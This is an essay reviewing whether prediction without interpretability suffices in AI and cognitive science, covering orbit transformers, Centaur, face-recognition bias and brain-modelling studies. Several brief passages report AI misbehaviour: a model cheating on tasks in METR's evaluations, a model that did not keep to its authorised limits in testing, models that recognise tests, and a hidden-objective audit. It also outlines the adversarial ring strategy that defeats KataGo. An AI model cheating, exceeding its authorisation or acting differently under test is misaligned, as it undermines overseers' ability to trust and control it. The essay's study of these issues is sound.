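An even simpler example is the textbook model of an epidemic, which has two main numbers: the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ for which a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a daily rate of about

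$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

so early data determine only this difference. Both $\beta = 1.3$ with $D = 1$ and $\beta = 0.35$ with $D = 20$ give a rate of 0.3. They fit the first weeks equally well, but the standard formula for the peak gives about 3% of the population infected at once in the first case and 58% in the second.

So a readable model can be just as underspecified as an opaque one, but the reader can see what is missing. $D$ is how long patients stay infectious, so doctors can measure it and rule out one of the two forecasts. Nobody can do that with a number in an embedding until someone works out what it represents.

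### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied a task whose correct mechanism is known. They simulated planets orbiting stars under Newton's laws, then trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million sequences, each from a different solar system, to predict each planet's next position. On systems it hadn't seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

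Kepler could also predict orbits, from the observation that they are ellipses. Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and applied to much else besides. To find out whether the transformer had made the same step, the researchers trained it further on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. A network that already works with masses and distances should learn this easily, because the force is a simple function of them:

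$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The transformer predicted forces poorly. The researchers then used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. The program found a different formula each time, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ and $F \propto \sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law for all five samples.

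The comparison is somewhat unfair because the comparison model was given the planet's mass, while a network that has seen only orbits has little to infer it from. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but the mass hardly affects the orbit, since a pebble with the same position and velocity would follow nearly the same path. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the transformer's forces were also poor for our own solar system, where it had some of the true forces to learn from and only a few planets' masses to infer.

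Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks trained on the moves of Othello games. When they fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, the reconstruction often had wrong pieces but the correct set of legal moves. The original training had rewarded the network for predicting moves, and two boards with the same legal moves are interchangeable for that purpose.

The researchers got all these results by observing how the networks behaved after more training, not by reading their representations, partly because they doubted that internal evidence would show how a network behaves on new data. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) then probed the orbit network for the planet's coordinates and recovered them only roughly, with an $R^2$ of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. For a circular orbit, the recovered positions formed four fuzzy clouds.

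The cause was the input format. The researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token with a randomly initialized embedding, so the network had to learn from examples that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Without accurate positions, it couldn't calculate distances, let alone a force that depends on $1/r^2$.

Liu and colleagues then trained new transformers that received coordinates as ordinary numbers, with noise added so the networks learned to tolerate small errors. They varied how many past positions each network received, and probed the networks for the force and the measurements of the ellipse.

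| Visible positions | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The networks seem to work like Newton when given two positions and like Kepler when given a hundred. The Kepler-like networks made better long-range predictions because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose the network with the best score would therefore reject the one that came closest to the law of gravity.

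This supports Hasson and colleagues' view on performance but counts against their view on explanation. They could fairly say that fitting a curve is the better way to predict ordinary orbits. But the ellipse would fail if another star passed close by, and physicists want to know about that case too. Liu and colleagues expect the Newton-like networks to perform better in unfamiliar situations but didn't test this. They also probed the networks without intervening on them, so the networks may not use the force when making predictions.

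### Two networks that draw the same skull

The tests so far all found a difference in behaviour. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared small networks that behave identically. Each network takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, so running it on every position produces a picture that shows everything the network does.

Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked, produced a network that drew a skull. Kumar and colleagues took the same architecture with new random weights and trained it in the conventional way to copy the skull, and the copy looked identical.

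The networks were quite different inside. In the bred one, the two sides of the skull came from the same computation. Symmetry was present from the early layers to the last, and separate neurons handled features such as the eyes and the mouth. The copy was fragmented into arbitrary fine patterns that didn't look like parts of a skull, and it had no symmetry until the last layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network could open the mouth or make one eye wink, while in the copy it only distorted the picture. The researchers also looked along rotated axes, in case the copy's features were readable as directions rather than as single neurons, but they found the same disorder.

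The difference doesn't matter to anyone who only wants this picture of a skull. People can rely on a system without looking inside it if it will never change and someone has checked its output for every possible input. The difference starts to matter when someone trains the network further.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this by training both kinds of network on only the area around the mouth, gradually opening it and then closing it, for 30 cycles. The bred network kept the rest of the skull largely intact, as it should have, while the face drawn by the conventional network slowly deteriorated. When the researchers instead painted an arbitrary X on one side of the skull, every network forgot badly, so an organised network resists forgetting only when the new material suits its organisation.

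They also added spare neurons to the bred networks, with connections so weak at first that the picture didn't change. The more they added, the more the networks forgot. This is awkward for the view that spare capacity is harmless as long as the fit stays smooth, although it concerns only tiny networks, and most of the changes they trained on came from the bred networks themselves. (The result also held for two changes that an image-editing program had designed, but not all such changes worked equally well.)

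Extending the result from skulls to language models is a big step, and Kumar and colleagues present it as a hypothesis. As one piece of evidence, they report that in three trials each, GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers but gave the wrong total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. This is very little evidence about an old model, and they acknowledge that such signs fade or vanish in larger ones. Cammarata's finding that most neurons in a large model have one main function doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true either, because fifty neurons could each have a clear function and still include five separate mechanisms for addition.

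If the hypothesis is right, developers may have to train for organisation directly. Lehman and Stanley reduced forgetting by training new networks to imitate the internal distances of a bred network. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes adding a learned term to the training objective to encourage regular internal patterns.

### Faces, Go and long tasks

High scores have hidden serious faults in all three abilities at the start of this debate. With faces, the fault is usually uneven accuracy. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The highest error rate was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

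The US standards agency NIST also found large gaps in face recognition, which is a different task from guessing sex. In 2019 it tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs. False-match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, and were typically highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa. Some algorithms developed in China did not have these higher rates for East Asian faces.

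An average can hide a gap of that size. Suppose a system falsely matches one in a million pairs of strangers overall, and 5% of the comparisons involve a group whose false-match rate is 100 times everyone else's. The rate is then about one in 60,000 for that group and one in six million for everyone else.

This fault fits the direct-fit theory well, because faces of a kind missing from the training data lie outside a network's interpolation zone. NIST's results for Chinese algorithms are consistent with training data being a large part of the cause. The remedy also fits the theory. Microsoft said that it had widened its training data, and its error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from about 21% to under 2% when Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the first test.

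The faults in Go programs have been harder to repair. Tony Wang and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet amateurs could beat the opponent. Its main strategy was to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which the opponent then surrounded and captured because KataGo failed to detect the threat. A strong amateur learned the strategy and used it to beat top programs without computer help during the games.

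KataGo apparently judges most groups of stones correctly by a method that fails when the group forms a ring. It had played a huge number of games against itself, and these positions are legal, so neither a lack of data nor a change in the rules explains the failure. Its ordinary record didn't reveal the problem because good players have little reason to enter such positions.

Researchers later tried three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trap, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some of them stopped the original attack, but none withstood attackers trained specifically against the improved program, and most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring. KataGo seems to have learned the examples rather than a general rule for when a group is safe, since with such a rule, examples of one kind of ring should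 have protected it against the others.

A language model's score can depend on whether cheating counts as success. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success, though it did not consider the figures robust. Anyone who saw only the higher figure would have badly misjudged which tasks the model could complete without cheating.

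### How people found the faults

A defender of Hasson and colleagues can point out that people discovered nearly all these faults without examining any representations. The pneumonia network's problem appeared at new hospitals, the fifty image networks differed on distorted photographs, and a hostile opponent exposed KataGo's weakness. In September 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in the company's own tests. Testers found that fault, too, by observing the model's behaviour.

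More varied data has also helped, as it did with Microsoft's program. BiT, which was trained on 300 million extra images, scored 55.5% on pixelated photographs, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50. BiT is also a larger network, so the data may not explain the whole difference. Given such cases, developers should first test their models more widely and report the results separately for each group and condition. That is usually much easier than interpreting a network, and it works on readable models too.

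But even a perfect score on 6,000 pairs of faces would leave room for a fairly high error rate. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million tests without a failure. Even then, the result holds only if future inputs resemble the tests, and an attacker deliberately chooses inputs that nobody has tried. A language model also has too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{80}$ sequences of twenty words, and a model could in principle behave badly after only one of them.

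A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, in which case more tests of the same kind won't help. Internal evidence could add the most here. It has already helped in a few cases. For example, researchers used a bracket-counting circuit in a sparse transformer to predict that the model would fail on long lists before they saw it fail. The audit of a model with a hidden objective also suggests that internal evidence helps, though the successful teams had the training data as well.

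In the cows and camels example, the investigator might learn what the network will do in the zoo without testing it there, even if she has only the usual photographs and none of cows on sand. She can train a probe to find the direction that encodes grass or sand, delete that direction and run the test again. If the network relies on the background alone, its accuracy should fall from 98% to about 50%, but if it relies on shape, its accuracy should barely change.

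This would be harder in practice. Grass almost always appears with a cow in her photographs, so the probe might find the direction for cows, and deleting it would ruin even a good network. She would also have to suspect the background before running the test. If the deletion did lower the score, her best next step would be to photograph a few cows on sand.

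## Predicting people and brains: the debate in cognitive science

A good model of a person should make the same mistakes people make, whereas a network that sorts cows from camels only has to label the animals correctly. Most adults can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. A program that repeats two hundred is a poor model of human memory because it lacks this limit, which is one of the main things a psychologist wants to explain.

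Cognitive scientists therefore often score a network by how well it predicts what people choose or how neurons respond. This is a fairer test for Hasson and colleagues, who proposed networks as models of the brain, but a network can still score well without working the way a brain does. A digital clock perfectly predicts the position of a mechanical clock's hands, but it runs on a quartz crystal and a chip instead of springs and gears, so nobody could use it to find out what dust would do to the gears.

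### Networks as models of vision

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) uses Guest and Martin's example of the two clocks to challenge the claim that image-recognition networks are the best available models of human vision. Much of the support for that claim comes from benchmarks such as Brain-Score, which rates networks by how well they predict neural activity and behaviour on average across all the images in a collection.

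One common way to compare a network with a brain uses distances. Researchers show both the same images and calculate how much the activity differs for each pair of images. They then correlate the two lists of distances. Here is a made-up example with three images:

| Pair | Distance in the brain | Distance in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 1 | 2 |
| Cat and car | 4 | 8 |
| Dog and car | 5 | 10 |

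The correlation is perfect. But suppose every picture of a dog has a small bright patch at the left edge, every picture of a cat has one 2 centimetres further in, and every picture of a car has one 10 centimetres in. A network that detects only the position of the patch would produce exactly these distances without responding to the animals or cars.

Dujmović and colleagues ran a more elaborate version of this test with recordings from macaques. They added patches to photographs so that a network could classify the objects by the patches alone. For some placements, the network matched the monkeys' neurons about as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did. The researchers chose those placements to get a match, so the result only shows what the measure can miss. But ordinary photographs contain confounds too. Elephant-shaped things nearly always have an elephant's texture, so a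 network that classifies objects by texture could predict neurons that respond to shape.

Bowers and colleagues also question how stable the scores are. When they wrote, the part of Brain-Score that covered a high-level visual area relied on data from three monkeys and two very similar sets of images. One network scored 0.783 on one set of recordings from an early visual area and 0.245 on another.

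They would rather test networks on controlled experiments, in which a researcher changes one thing about an image and predicts the effect. One example is uncrowding. People find it harder to judge whether the upper of two short vertical lines is shifted left or right when a square surrounds the lines. Adding more squares on either side makes the task easier again, apparently because people group the squares together and see the lines separately. Standard networks don't show this effect. Networks also do badly at predicting which unfamiliar 3D shapes people find similar. In one study, the best network was 64% accurate (guessing gives 50%), while a model built on explicit assumptions about shape reached 87%.

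Several commentators replied that failures like these are a reason to improve the networks. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023), in *Going after the bigger picture*, agree that predictive power isn't enough, but call it a necessary condition and a good starting point. They regard the high capacity of networks as "a feature, not a bug", because a model of vision has to work on real images. Researchers can also experiment on a network, as Dobs and colleagues did when they removed the units that mattered most for faces. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, add that networks make testable predictions for any image, which psychological theories generally don't.

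In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers and colleagues deny that they want to abandon networks. They object to dismissing models that explain experimental results just because they can't take a photograph as input. That seems right, and it narrows the dispute. Both sides accept testing networks in controlled experiments, and anyone with a particular network can find out whether it shows uncrowding.

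Bowers and colleagues report that two commentaries in the exchange noted a recent trend in which networks that are better at recognising objects get lower Brain-Scores. If the trend is real, then beyond a certain point, making a network more accurate can make it a worse model of the brain. Another commentary, however, pointed to a network trained on four billion images that resembles people much more closely in its behaviour.

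### A language model trained on ten million choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) turned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B into Centaur, a model meant to predict human behaviour. To train it, they transcribed 160 psychology experiments into text, including the instructions, what each participant saw and what the participant chose. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in gambling, memory, planning and many other tasks.

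Binz and colleagues left Llama's own weights unchanged and trained about 105 million added weights, equal to 0.15% of the original number, to predict the participants' choices. That is about ten added weights per choice. Even with this many examples, longer training led to overfitting, so they went through the data only once.

They scored each model by the probability $p$ that it had given to the choice a person actually made. The score is the average of

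$$-\log p$$

so lower is better. Someone who gives each of two options a probability of one half scores 0.69. On participants whose data they had held back, Centaur averaged 0.44, Llama 0.58 and a set of specialised cognitive models 0.56. These figures correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57%. Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one of the experiments they compared.

Centaur's advantage over the cognitive models is real but probably somewhat inflated. Researchers usually fit a cognitive model to each person separately, but Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everybody. Centaur, however, could use a participant's earlier choices to adjust to that person's habits.

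They also tested Centaur on experiments that were missing from its training data.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The first result is good evidence that Centaur can handle a new setting, since the training data had described the task with spaceships and the test used magic carpets. The second is less impressive than it looks because the specialised model was a weak comparison. It used parameters from a task with two options and did only a little better than guessing, which would score 1.10. The third is hard to count as a success. A score of 1.65 corresponds to a probability of 19%, and the questions came from the American law school entrance test, which normally offers five answers. If the experiment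 did too, guessing would have done slightly better.

### Tests of what Centaur learned

Critics soon found behaviour that no person would show. Science (2025) reported complaints that Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and give superhuman reaction times. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers et al.) argues that the model lacks the most basic limits of human cognition and responds absurdly to simple changes or absurd instructions.

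Binz and colleagues found that Centaur helps to predict reaction times, because people tend to take longer over choices where its predictions are less certain. But they used a separate statistical model to turn that uncertainty into a time, and nothing in Centaur itself takes longer over a harder choice.

Other critics asked whether Centaur's predictions depend on the task at all. Researchers at Zhejiang University tested this in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), using four tasks where Centaur had predicted people especially well. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four when they removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial, and when they replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. When they left only the list of earlier choices, it still beat those models on two of the four.

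Ordering Centaur to output J is a weaker test than it seems. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict people, and the transcript after the order showed a person who plainly wasn't obeying it. A sensible forecaster would expect that person to keep choosing other letters. Centaur also predicted significantly better with the original text in every task, so it makes some use of the instructions or the descriptions.

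The test with only the earlier choices is more revealing, because a model that doesn't know what the options were can't be simulating how a person weighs them. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu similarly found that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of a person's choices, and that Centaur did worse than the specialised models on some tasks once they removed the choice history. Relying on these patterns is a shortcut in the sense used earlier. But people's choices evidently depend a lot on what they chose before, and the specialised models leave much of this out.

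Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* how a model can predict well without behaving like a person. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines 100 times. Machine 1 pays out more often until trial 50, when the machines swap payout rates. The player sticks with machine 1 until trial 55, then switches to machine 2 for good. A model that always predicts that the player will repeat their previous choice is right in 98 of the 99 trials after the first. But when the model plays by itself, it never switches machines, because payouts don't affect its choices.

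Namazova and colleagues therefore had Centaur play using its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In the slot-machine task, it switched machines less clearly than the untrained Llama did, and in some runs it never switched. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where players must discover a hidden rule that changes without warning, Centaur made far more errors than people did. Centaur had not been trained on that test. A specialised model both predicted people better and behaved more like them.

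Namazova and colleagues disagree with Binz and colleagues about Centaur's behaviour on a third task. People choosing between two options explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play this game by itself, and reported that it earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that it did not reproduce the effect of having more choices left. Binz and colleagues measured average rewards and a parameter for exploration, while Namazova and colleagues followed the share of good choices from trial to trial. The second test is more demanding, because matching an average is easier than matching the pattern that produced it.

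Some critics would remain unsatisfied even if Centaur passed all these tests. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) describe it as a model of behaviour without cognition. They point out that serious theories of memory rule out certain patterns, such as memories becoming easier to recall as time passes, or longer lists being easier to remember than shorter ones. A network like Centaur could probably fit either pattern if it were trained on data that showed it. Its success on human data therefore doesn't explain why these patterns are absent from human memory.

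### Getting a readable model from an opaque one

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a theory and don't claim that it already is one. To illustrate how it could help, they use an experiment in which people chose between two products after reading positive or negative ratings from four experts who differed in reliability.

They first asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the participants' choices. It suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. The researchers turned this into a formula and measured its fit by

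$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\log L$$

where $L$ is the probability that the model gives to all the choices together and $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters. Lower is better. The suggested rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5, so people's choices were more predictable than the rule implied.

The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule didn't. In all of them, a person had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Suppose the best expert recommends product A and the two worst recommend B. Counting ratings gives A one point and B two. A rule that follows the best expert, with weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, gives A one point and B 0.375. DeepSeek's rule always picks B here, because there is no tie. Averaging the two scores gives A 1 and B about 1.19, so a person might easily choose either. When Binz and colleagues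 replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two scores, the AIC fell to 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's.

The evidence comes from very few people, because the analysis covered only the test set, about a tenth of the experiment's fewer than 100 participants. Still, this is an attractive way to use an opaque model. Centaur showed how much of the behaviour was predictable, and the researchers could then improve the readable model until it predicted the behaviour equally well. After that, they no longer needed Centaur to predict those choices.

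Another *Nature* paper from the same year took a more direct route. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (2025), Ji-An, Benna and Mattar trained networks with only one to four units to predict the choices of individual people and animals in six reward-learning tasks. (Ji-An and Mattar had also worked on Centaur.) A standard model of such tasks keeps a value $V$ for each option and updates it after a reward $r$:

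$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

If $V$ is 0.5, the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the reward is 1, the new value is 0.75. The formula fixes the shape of the update in advance, and only $\alpha$ can vary. A tiny network can learn a different shape from the data.

These networks often predicted choices better than the classical models and as well as much larger networks. They are also small enough to interpret completely. The entire memory of a network with one unit is a single number, so a researcher can graph how each outcome changes it. Such graphs can show, for example, that a reward has less effect on someone who already strongly prefers an option.

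A tiny network learns one individual's behaviour in one task, so unlike Centaur, it can't predict behaviour in a new experiment. But within the tasks the tiny networks learned, larger networks predicted behaviour almost no better. This counts against the strong claim in *Statistical prediction alone cannot identify good models of behavior* (Srivastava, Sifar and Srinivasan, 2023) that prediction and explanation inevitably diverge when researchers fit large models to limited samples of noisy behaviour. The claim may be true of the large model itself, but that model can still lead researchers to a small one that both predicts and explains behaviour.

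### Predicting the brain's response to words

Goldstein, Hasson and Nastase have since tested the ideas in their paper *Direct-fit to nature* on brain recordings. For *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022), they and their colleagues recorded from electrodes in the brains of nine epilepsy patients while the patients listened to a podcast. They predicted each electrode's activity from a weighted sum of the numbers in GPT-2's embedding of each word, and tested the predictions on words they had left out of the fitting. GPT-2's embeddings predicted the activity better than older embeddings, which represent a word the same way in every context.

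In a larger 2025 study, Goldstein and colleagues recorded patients' neural activity during about 100 hours of ordinary conversation. Embeddings from Whisper, a network that turns speech into text, predicted this activity better than symbolic categories such as the type of speech sound or the part of speech. Early processing in Whisper best matched brain areas for hearing and movement, and later processing best matched areas for language.

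This is a serious result for direct fit, because the researchers tested it on natural conversations and against categories that linguists have long used. But an embedding contains hundreds of numbers and usually includes the information in the categories. Its better performance shows that the categories leave out something that affects the brain. The brain may still use the categories, and another readable description might do better.

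*Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested a different set of readable variables. A language model answered 35 yes-or-no questions about each stretch of text that people heard, such as whether it mentioned a place, and the researchers used only those answers to predict brain activity. The answers predicted both brain scans and electrode recordings better than the existing methods in the comparison, which included embeddings. Because each answer has a plain meaning, the fitted weights also show which parts of the brain respond to which kinds of content. These maps agreed with earlier research and with a new experiment.

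The two groups' results don't contradict each other. Goldstein and colleagues' model outperformed one built from categories of sound and grammar, while Singh and colleagues asked mainly about meaning. As with Breiman's trees and forests, outperforming one readable model is little evidence that the best readable model would also lose. A language model answered the 35 questions, and nobody can follow how it arrived at each answer. But a person could check those answers by answering the same questions, and nobody can check the 35th number in an embedding that way.

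The significance of all such results also depends on the ceiling, which is the share of variation in brain responses that a model could explain. Bowers and colleagues discuss a 2021 study that reported predicting nearly 100% of the explainable variation in responses to written sentences, but in three of its four datasets that was only 4% to 10% of the total. Brain recordings are noisy, so a low ceiling isn't the modellers' fault, but a perfect score against it still leaves most of the signal unexplained. The same models also predicted activity outside the language areas, in some analyses better than inside them, so the match may not be specific to language.

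### Whether accuracy costs understanding

In *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (2021), the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that neuroscientists face a trade-off between prediction and understanding. She examines network models of the visual system and of the motor cortex, the area that controls movement. A simple, easily grasped account of the motor cortex treats each neuron as a vote for its preferred direction of movement. A neural network can predict movements more accurately from the same recordings, but researchers learn less about the brain from it.

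Her explanation is that understanding often depends on models that are strictly false. The swing of a pendulum is a standard example from physics. Its period is roughly

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$$

where $L$ is the length and $g$ the strength of gravity. The formula ignores air resistance and assumes a small swing. A computer simulation that includes both will predict a real pendulum better, but the formula tells us at once that a pendulum four times as long takes twice as long to swing. If understanding comes from leaving things out, then adding them back to improve the predictions will tend to reduce it.

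This account fits a lot of scientific practice, but not every gain in accuracy requires giving up a model that people can read. The averaged rule for expert ratings was as accurate as Centaur, the tiny networks were as accurate as large ones, and 35 questions did better than embeddings. In each case, researchers improved prediction and kept the model readable. The trade-off may still hold at the limit of accuracy, where the remaining improvements come from thousands of small effects.

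In *Putting psychology to the test* (2021), Roberta Rocca and Tal Yarkoni deny that a simple model is automatically interpretable. For example, a formula might predict teenagers' moods from the time they spend on their phones. If a researcher adds hours of sleep to the formula, the coefficient for phone use may shrink or even change sign, because late-night phone use also reduces sleep. Both formulas are easy to read, but the researcher can't safely interpret the coefficient in either one without knowing what causes what.

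The product-rating study has a similar problem. Binz and colleagues interpret their final model as evidence that people combine two heuristics, and they contrast it with the older idea that people give each expert a fixed weight. But if the model averages the two heuristics' scores equally, the result is

$$1,\quad 0.75,\quad 0.625,\quad 0.5625$$

for the four experts, which is a fixed weight for each expert. The older model also used fixed weights, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which fall less steeply. "People mix two heuristics" and "people trust the best expert more than we assumed" would then predict exactly the same choices. The formula is as readable as anyone could want, and it still doesn't determine which of these a person is doing.

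Rocca and Yarkoni are therefore right that simplicity doesn't guarantee a correct interpretation. But a simple formula makes the ambiguity easy to find. Finding it here took a few lines of arithmetic, while answering the equivalent question about Centaur would require interventions on a network with 70 billion weights.

### Whether a language model is a theory of language

This argument has been sharpest in linguistics. For decades, Noam Chomsky has held that children hear too little language to learn its grammar from examples alone, so people must be born with strong constraints on which grammars they can learn. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023), Steven Piantadosi argued that language models learn grammar from text without such constraints built in. He also argued that the models should count as theories of language because they are precise, can be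 run on a computer, and make predictions about any sentence, whereas many linguistic theories cover only selected examples.

Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull took the opposite view in a *New York Times* essay that year. They argued that a theory of language has to explain why people speak the languages they do and not others. They claimed that models like ChatGPT learn real languages no more easily than languages people could never acquire. If so, these models don't explain human language, just as a network that could fit any pattern of forgetting wouldn't explain human memory.

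Kallini and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, trained small GPT-2 models on English and on altered versions of it. Some versions shuffled the words, and others moved the marking on a verb a fixed number of words along, which no known language does. The models learned English more readily than the altered versions, though only slightly so for some of the rules. The claim that language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones therefore seems to be wrong, at least for these models and languages.

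A language model that needs a thousand years' worth of a child's experience can't show that a child's experience is enough to learn a language. Researchers can also settle this question, by training models on only as many words as a child hears. Bowers and colleagues add that a child is probably trying to communicate rather than predict the next word, so a model that succeeded with that many words might still learn differently.

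Suppose a model learned English from about as many words as a child hears and could not learn any impossible language. Piantadosi could call it a successful theory. Chomsky could still ask which property of the network rules out the impossible languages, and pointing to its billion weights and training text would not answer his question. More experiments of the same kind would not settle the disagreement, because both would accept all the results.

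### Facts and standards of explanation

Thompson argues in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* that much of the controversy over networks as models of the brain is really about what counts as scientific progress. The disputes over uncrowding, Centaur's exploration and impossible languages are exceptions, because each side has made a claim that further tests could show to be false. Whether embeddings predict the brain better than the best readable variables is also testable, although researchers would have to search hard for those variables.

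Even a network that predicted every choice, error and hesitation of any person in any experiment would not settle the remaining disagreement. Popov (2023), who studies memory, thinks a theory should convince us only if it can predict individuals in any new task, and this network would pass that test. Hasson and colleagues' glass-box argument implies that they would accept the network as an explanation if they also knew its architecture, learning rule and objective. Orr and colleagues would not, because they think a theory of cognition has to state mechanisms in cognitive terms.

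*Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, a 2026 essay in The Transmitter, offers another standard. It argues that a theory is a description of many observations that is short enough for a person to work through in their head. Hodgkin and Huxley's model of how a neuron fires has four variables, and a scientist can use it to work out what would happen if sodium entered more slowly. The essay admits that the public pays for medicines, not for scientists' pleasure in understanding. The combined budgets of the two main American science agencies are about 250 times that of the national arts fund, and few taxpayers would object if predictions alone led to cures.

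The essay argues that compression is valuable because it helps with new problems. Newton's law was barely more accurate than the old astronomy, but it also covered falling apples and tides, which the orbit-predicting transformer could not have done. In psychology, researchers invented a model of how people accumulate evidence before deciding, and later found that it also described the firing of single neurons.

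This makes part of the argument about standards a question of fact again. If short theories carry over to new situations better than large networks do, even someone who cares only about prediction has a reason to want them. Centaur's failure on card sorting and the specialised model's success there both fit that idea, but a single task is weak evidence. A larger network with more varied training might do well on card sorting and on any other task the critics chose.

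How far a theory can be compressed also depends on what it explains. Lillicrap and Kording doubted that anyone could shorten what an adult knows about balloons and clowns. If they are right, there can be no short theory of that knowledge, but there could still be one of how people learn such facts, or why they forget them at the rate they do. Predicting which word a particular person will say next may require the huge model, but explaining why people can hold only about seven digits in mind probably doesn't.

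## Whether consequential decisions need an explanation

A psychologist can use a network like Centaur for years without being able to explain its predictions, but a hospital that wants a network to help choose which patients to send home has to decide much sooner whether accuracy is a good enough reason to rely on it.

In December 2017, researchers at NIPS, a major machine-learning conference, debated whether interpretability is necessary in machine learning. Rich Caruana and Patrice Simard, both of Microsoft, argued that it is. Kilian Weinberger of Cornell University and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, argued that it is not.

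LeCun compared testing a network with testing a drug, according to a reader's comment on *now andy hear one* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Drug companies test in stages, starting with animals, and stop a trial early if too many patients die or if the drug clearly works. He argued that the test results are what count in the end, and noted that doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Caruana replied that people notice some faults only when they can interpret the results. LeCun conceded only that testers have to be careful.

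LeCun made a similar argument about theory in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, after a speaker at the same conference compared machine learning to alchemy. He wrote that engineers have almost always built working devices before anyone understood them. That is a good reason not to wait for a theory before building a network, but it doesn't help a hospital decide when to start using one.

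The blog post suggests that the need for an explanation depends on how easily and safely new data can be collected. In medicine, collecting data can lead to deaths, so people need to be able to check whether a model makes sense. A Go program can generate unlimited games, so there is no reason to interpret it, according to the post. Although a lost game of Go harms nobody, KataGo's trouble with rings of stones shows that a serious fault can persist even with unlimited data.

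### A surgeon with a 90% cure rate

In a February 2020 Twitter post, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the case for accuracy by asking readers to imagine that they had cancer and had to choose between two surgeons. The AI surgeon has a 90% cure rate but can't explain how it works, and the human surgeon has an 80% cure rate. Hinton asked, "Do you want the AI surgeon to be illegal?"

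Most people in the field would probably answer no to Hinton's question. At a 2018 conference, a speaker had offered a machine-learning audience a similar choice, between a robot that killed 2% of its patients and a surgeon who killed 15%, and all but one person voted for the robot. Hinton asks about a ban, so even someone who prefers the human surgeon could answer no. Rudin rejects the choice itself, because nobody has shown that the better surgeon has to be opaque.

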